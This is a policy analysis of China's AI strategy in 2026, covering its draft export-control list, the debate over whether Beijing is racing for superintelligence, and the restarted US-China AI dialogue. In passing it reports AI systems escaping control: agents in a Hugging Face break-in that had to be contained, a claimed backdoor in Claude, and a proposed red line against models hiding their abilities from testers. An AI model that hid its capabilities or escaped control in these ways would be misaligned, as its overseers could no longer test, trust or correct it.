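On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministries invited public comments until 15 November. Exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list comes out.

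For AI, the draft would ban the export of tools that generate and mutate malicious code. It would also ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for a longer list of technologies, including AI that helps find software flaws, designs for stacked AI chips, and voiceprint recognition.

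The exemptions are broad. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is exporting it, but one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, or puts a lightweight version on a device, is not, the commerce ministry explained. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is also exempt. Publishing restricted AI technology as open source would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically and almost at once. It promises the same for data centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves overseas, for having chips made abroad, and for joint research. Members of WAICO would get further help with the exports they need for training and shared technology.

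The ministry's spokesperson justified all this on safety grounds, citing the same "inherent and secondary risks" that Xi had named in July and the need to keep AI under human control. But the experts Global Times interviewed talked mostly about stopping the outflow of core technologies. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said the list would keep other countries from "cherry-picking" the most advanced ones. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reported that officials and experts described the draft as a way to protect both national security and core technologies.

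The ban on malicious-code tools looks like real safety policy, because such tools are dangerous in anyone's hands. The rest of the list looks more like protection of know-how. It includes chip designs, which pose no risk of escaping human control, and methods for making solar cells, in which China leads the world. If the ministries mainly feared what advanced models might do, they would worry most about open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, but the draft gives open release the easiest licence. Open release gives away only some of the know-how, because a company can publish a finished model and keep its training data and methods to itself.

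### The argument that China is racing

The case that Beijing is racing rests on what the government and companies have done since R1. Xi admitted that China was behind and ordered a national effort to catch up. Officials brought the most successful founders close to the leadership, reportedly discouraged them from visiting the United States, and then moved to keep advanced methods from leaving China. When Anthropic's Mythos showed in 2026 how much AI could help hackers, it caused worry in Beijing, but Chinese companies also tried to build their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

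In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, Chris McGuire argued that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the White House under President Biden. He thinks China's leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear a terrorist with a dangerous model, and that they treat safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where by his account the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also points to chip smuggling, the copying of American models by training on their answers, and China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control.

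McGuire thinks only a larger American lead would change Beijing's mind. He puts the lead at eight months and believes stricter chip controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to accept limits on both sides, because its fear of American AI would outweigh its hope of catching up.

His account of Geneva is incomplete, since the Chinese delegation also included regulators and economic planners. The two governments have since set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, but neither sets the limits on what China may build that he says it will refuse. His point about incentives is harder to rebut. A country that is behind has good reason to reject a cap that would keep it behind, and none of China's main texts on AI governance proposes one. But China would have the same incentive if it only wanted strong companies and its own supply of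 chips. Refusing limits is therefore evidence that Beijing puts catching up ahead of shared restraint, but it does not show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the Americans do.

### The reply, and what would settle the matter

Racing for superintelligence requires believing in what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI will eventually do most AI research, so even a small lead will keep growing until the leader can easily disarm everyone else. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. Anyone who holds this view will see coming second as a catastrophe and may accept large risks to avoid it.

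Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign in what China says and does in public that its leaders want to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They allow that some of these people believe the story, while others, many of them in the technology industry, may be exaggerating the Chinese threat to get policies they want. They also warn that the story could come true, because Beijing may feel forced to race if Washington acts as though a race is under way. McGuire's "maximum pressure" is the kind of policy that could have this effect.

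Chinese officials, like Americans, have described AI as a competition between countries. The State Council called it "a new focus of international competition" in 2017, according to China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence*, and *People's Daily* has blamed China's historical weakness on turning away from new technology. These views give China a reason to master AI and spread it through the economy, as Britain did with steam, but they do not imply that the first country to cross some threshold wins everything.

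The two explanations predict different conduct, and some of it is visible from outside.

| Evidence | If China wants superintelligence first | If China wants adoption and independence | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets in state plans | Goals for machine capability | Goals for use | AI Plus sets goals for use |
| Computing power | A few huge training projects, using the best chips from anywhere | Wide distribution, and Chinese chips even when they are slower | Regulators discouraged some Nvidia purchases in 2025; companies still seek American chips |
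| Secrecy | The best models stay in China | Companies publish models or sell access abroad | Open release continues, but controls on know-how are coming |
| Safety rules | Officials waive tests that cause delay | Officials keep them | Registration and testing remain compulsory, with much of the testing aimed at political content |

The entry on chips counts heavily against a race for superintelligence. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Leaders who believed that a few months could decide the future would hardly turn away computing power to help domestic chipmakers. The entry on secrecy has shifted toward a race. Rendall and colleagues support their case by noting that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared.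 China's draft list is a step toward such controls, but a small one as long as foreigners can use Chinese models online and download many of them.

Chinese talk of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is the strongest challenge to the reply. Some of China's most important companies openly say they want to build it. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's primary objective in February 2025, and that September he said it was only a step towards superintelligence. So it is no longer true that only Americans talk about superintelligence. But Wu was describing a business strategy and a future market, and he did not claim that the first country to succeed would dominate the rest.

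The leadership has used the term as well. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean AGI or simply "general-purpose AI", and in the same sentence asked officials to guard against the risks. Two years later its study session stressed applications, and AI Plus then did the same. The Chinese state's published plans suggest that it is competing hard over adoption and self-reliance, while some of the companies it relies on are aiming at superintelligence. This difference may not last, because the government has drawn those companies into its national project. If their models came close to superintelligence, it could adopt that goal without having to found a laboratory.

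## Scholars' case for safety cooperation, and what followed the shocks of 2026

While some of China's AI companies named superintelligence as their goal, several of the country's best-connected scholars warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. They wanted Beijing and Washington to deal with that danger together. In 2026 the two governments started talking about AI again, after a gap of more than two years. Trade diplomacy explains a good deal of that change, though the scholars' warnings and the year's shocks may also have contributed.

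### Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and their network

In his July 2026 *People's Daily* interview, translated by Pekingnology, Xue Lan called loss of control the most worrying AI risk, ahead of malicious use and social disruption. He thinks it has already begun to appear. He was most specific about the danger of AI repeatedly improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He also said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, Xue talked about self-improvement and neither endorsed nor rejected the idea.

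He bases his case for Chinese leadership on history. Europeans and Americans lived through the early industrial revolutions and remember how painful they were, he argues, whereas the new technologies reached China only once they were mature. With AI, China is among the leaders and has to find the way forward itself. He sees "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present. He also expects Chinese companies to profit from building AI systems in developing countries. In this account, acting responsibly also benefits China commercially, which makes the argument easy for Beijing to accept. It doesn't address what China should do when safety conflicts with its companies' commercial interests.

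Xue has also made his case to Americans. On 29 April 2026, he and Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined a Capitol Hill event by video. Senator Bernie Sanders held the event to discuss the dangers of runaway AI, and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger sat on the panel. According to *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong 2026), Sanders's guests discussed how far the two countries could collaborate despite their rivalry. Trump flew to Beijing for a summit two weeks later, but Sanders has no say in the administration's policy, and there is no sign that his event affected the summit.

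Andrew Yao, who has worked mainly among scientists, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western researchers agree on joint statements. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines. Deception matters because tests of a dangerous model are of little use if the model can hide its abilities.

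Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, are the best-known figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association based on dozens of interviews. CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua. It represents China abroad and advises the government, but unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself when the paper was written. Several of its member institutions do, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

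The body's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses the order and calls it a research network. The membership reflects both aims. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the safety specialists.

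They also proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by whether China's top leaders would engage seriously with the risks of the most advanced systems at WAIC in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments would follow. The leaders have since engaged with these risks, most plainly in Xi's 2026 speech on loss of control, but they have committed to very little. Even the change in language is uncertain evidence of CnAISDA's influence, because Xi could have taken the idea from other advisers or from foreign research.

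### What Chinese experts wanted from Washington

Chinese experts published a burst of essays around Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Concordia AI summarised four of them in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. All four favour talks, which is unsurprising because a safety organisation selected them in the week of a summit. They disagree about how much to attempt and who should lead.

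Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, made the most modest proposal. She thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers cooperation on narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk. Her examples include methods for testing models, exercises that rehearse an AI emergency, and a way to communicate during a real one. She worries in particular that one government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

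Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the November 2024 statement in which the Chinese and American presidents affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to join that commitment, and China and the United States to work out detailed procedures for implementing it. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he proposes that the two sides agree on red lines for its use.

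Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is more guarded. She accepts that seeking safety through a technological lead may make each side less safe. But she insists that any exchange of incident reports and testing methods must go both ways, and says China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US." She also warns governments against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. She wants developing countries to take part in AI governance, and opposes leaving it to two or three technological powers.

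The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign-policy think tank, argued in an essay that only China and the United States have the resources and standing to lead other countries towards effective rules. CICIR cited Mythos, an American model with unusual hacking skills, as evidence that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global problem. It could instead have presented the model simply as an American weapon.

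*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), published by Fudan University's AI governance centre ten days after the summit, shows distrust of American motives more plainly. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world." The centre thought this looked like an attempt to write the rules for everyone. It considers chips the most easily checked test of either side's sincerity.

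It also explains why China would keep developing its own chips during talks. Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Besides the payment to the US government, Washington required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials feared tampering and hidden access, and agreeing to the terms would have meant accepting American authority over the supply chain. The Fudan centre supports dialogue on safety, but it does not expect China to build critical computing infrastructure on supplies that Washington can cut off.

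### The official talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Fudan centre calls it in-depth and constructive. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, judges that it made no meaningful progress and, like McGuire, blames the fact that the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Concordia AI credits the dialogue with the nuclear statement six months later. No second round followed. The Fudan centre dates the standstill to Trump's return to office in January 2025, but eight months had already passed under Biden without another meeting.

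When Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to restart talks, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the two governments but gave no details of its scope. Bessent was much more specific, saying the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

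Xiao (2026) was still dissatisfied in September. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she observed that Beijing had asked for substantive technical talks without publishing its own agenda, which had let the United States propose many of the topics. She suggested starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. For example, the two governments could name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. She also wanted a joint technical group to meet regularly to discuss testing and incident reporting.

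The new round opened in New York on 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that AI was on the agenda with trade and rare earths, and that Bessent expected to discuss both open and closed models. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives AI one sentence in the text, without details.

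Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Those consultations had reached their eighth round, so AI is now part of regular meetings between senior officials. But a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the safety work. The officials both sides named were economic negotiators, which is awkward for the Americans who had faulted China for bringing the wrong people to Geneva.

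During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, the governments agreed to establish the dialogue, hold its next round in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel is the firmest result of the year, because the Americans had publicly proposed such a mechanism and Chinese state media then announced one. But the wording changed from a "notification mechanism", which suggests that each side should tell the other when something goes wrong, to a "communication channel", which only gives each side the means to do so.

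The channel closely resembles what Chinese scholars had recommended. Xiao had proposed designated emergency contacts three weeks earlier, and in May both she and Cai had raised communication about incidents. But Washington proposed the channel, so the resemblance doesn't show that the scholars influenced Beijing. They may have made it easier for Chinese officials to accept it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling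 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented these as contrasting approaches. The two presidents do differ on international rules, but Xi also called AI an engine of growth in his speech to the APEC leaders and urged them to use more of it.

On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's general remark about human control, or Beijing may have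 preferred not to publicise a promise about its armed forces. Until a Chinese official confirms the agreement, it is known only from the American account of a private conversation.

Both governments tightened technology controls between September and November. China published its draft export list in October. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had asked both sides not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. Bessent saw no contradiction, and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

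He also mentioned that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200 chips. This is some evidence against McGuire's charge that Beijing uses safety talks to get American technology, since if chips were Beijing's main aim, it would probably have let its companies buy the ones on offer. The evidence is not conclusive, because Beijing may be holding out for better chips or for an end to the controls.

### How much Mythos had to do with it

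Anthropic announced Mythos in April and the presidents agreed in May to hold talks, so the model appears to have prompted them. Some American evidence supports this. Before the summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month, and he had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. In July, Reuters described the planned talks as an attempt to deal with the risks that each country's most advanced models posed to the other, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

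Chinese experts were already asking for talks before Mythos became public. At the World Economic Forum in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. The shock therefore seems to have changed minds in Washington more than in Beijing. A change of personnel also contributed to the shift in Washington. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory role in March, and Bessent, who was already negotiating with China on trade, became the main American voice on the subject.

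Bessent said that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead, and that China was interested because of that lead. The Fudan centre concluded instead that Washington had at last recognised China as a peer. It cited Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a widely used benchmark in March 2026. But the same index puts American private investment in AI at about 23 times China's.

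The narrow gap between American and Chinese models and the shock of Mythos probably led to the talks together. Singer expected Chinese models to match Mythos's hacking abilities soon. Washington could have relied on controlling its own laboratories if China had been five years behind, but Chinese companies were only months behind, so keeping such tools away from criminals required Beijing's help. The trade negotiations then provided the meetings and most of the participants.

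### Caution inside China

Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in have so far changed what Chinese officials say about safety more clearly than what they require of companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down in making their models more capable, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

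Beijing had a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic. In May, while Trump was in Beijing, the company had published a paper in which it warned that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the chip controls to close the gap, and the Fudan centre read it as a call to slow China down. Neither government was willing to ask its own companies to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that it would help China catch up, while Guo did not cite the race with the United States to justify his position.

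On 15 September Guo took a softer line. He said the speed of AI's development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the authorities had released the day before. It updates China's classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative measures against them. These recommendations are weaker evidence of caution than the internet regulator's binding rules. The timing is also weak evidence, because the first two versions came out in September 2024 and September 2025, and a third was due with or without a shock.

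Chinese research on extreme risks has made more measurable progress. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Specialists from the two countries therefore have technical results to compare, which they lacked in Geneva. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, have also begun to raise safety testing and responsible release when discussing AGI. Their companies still make those decisions themselves.

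Xiao used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for cooperation. She stressed that containing the OpenAI system had depended partly on an open-source Chinese model from Z.ai. This is a good argument for contacts between the two countries, and a convenient one for China's policy of open release. The incident also supports her warning in May about malfunctions. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of its software or the US government had ordered an attack.

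Other Chinese precautions treated American AI as a security threat. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. Such measures may protect each country's networks, but they make it harder for the two sides' engineers to examine each other's systems. Xiao wants the official dialogue to begin with that kind of exchange.
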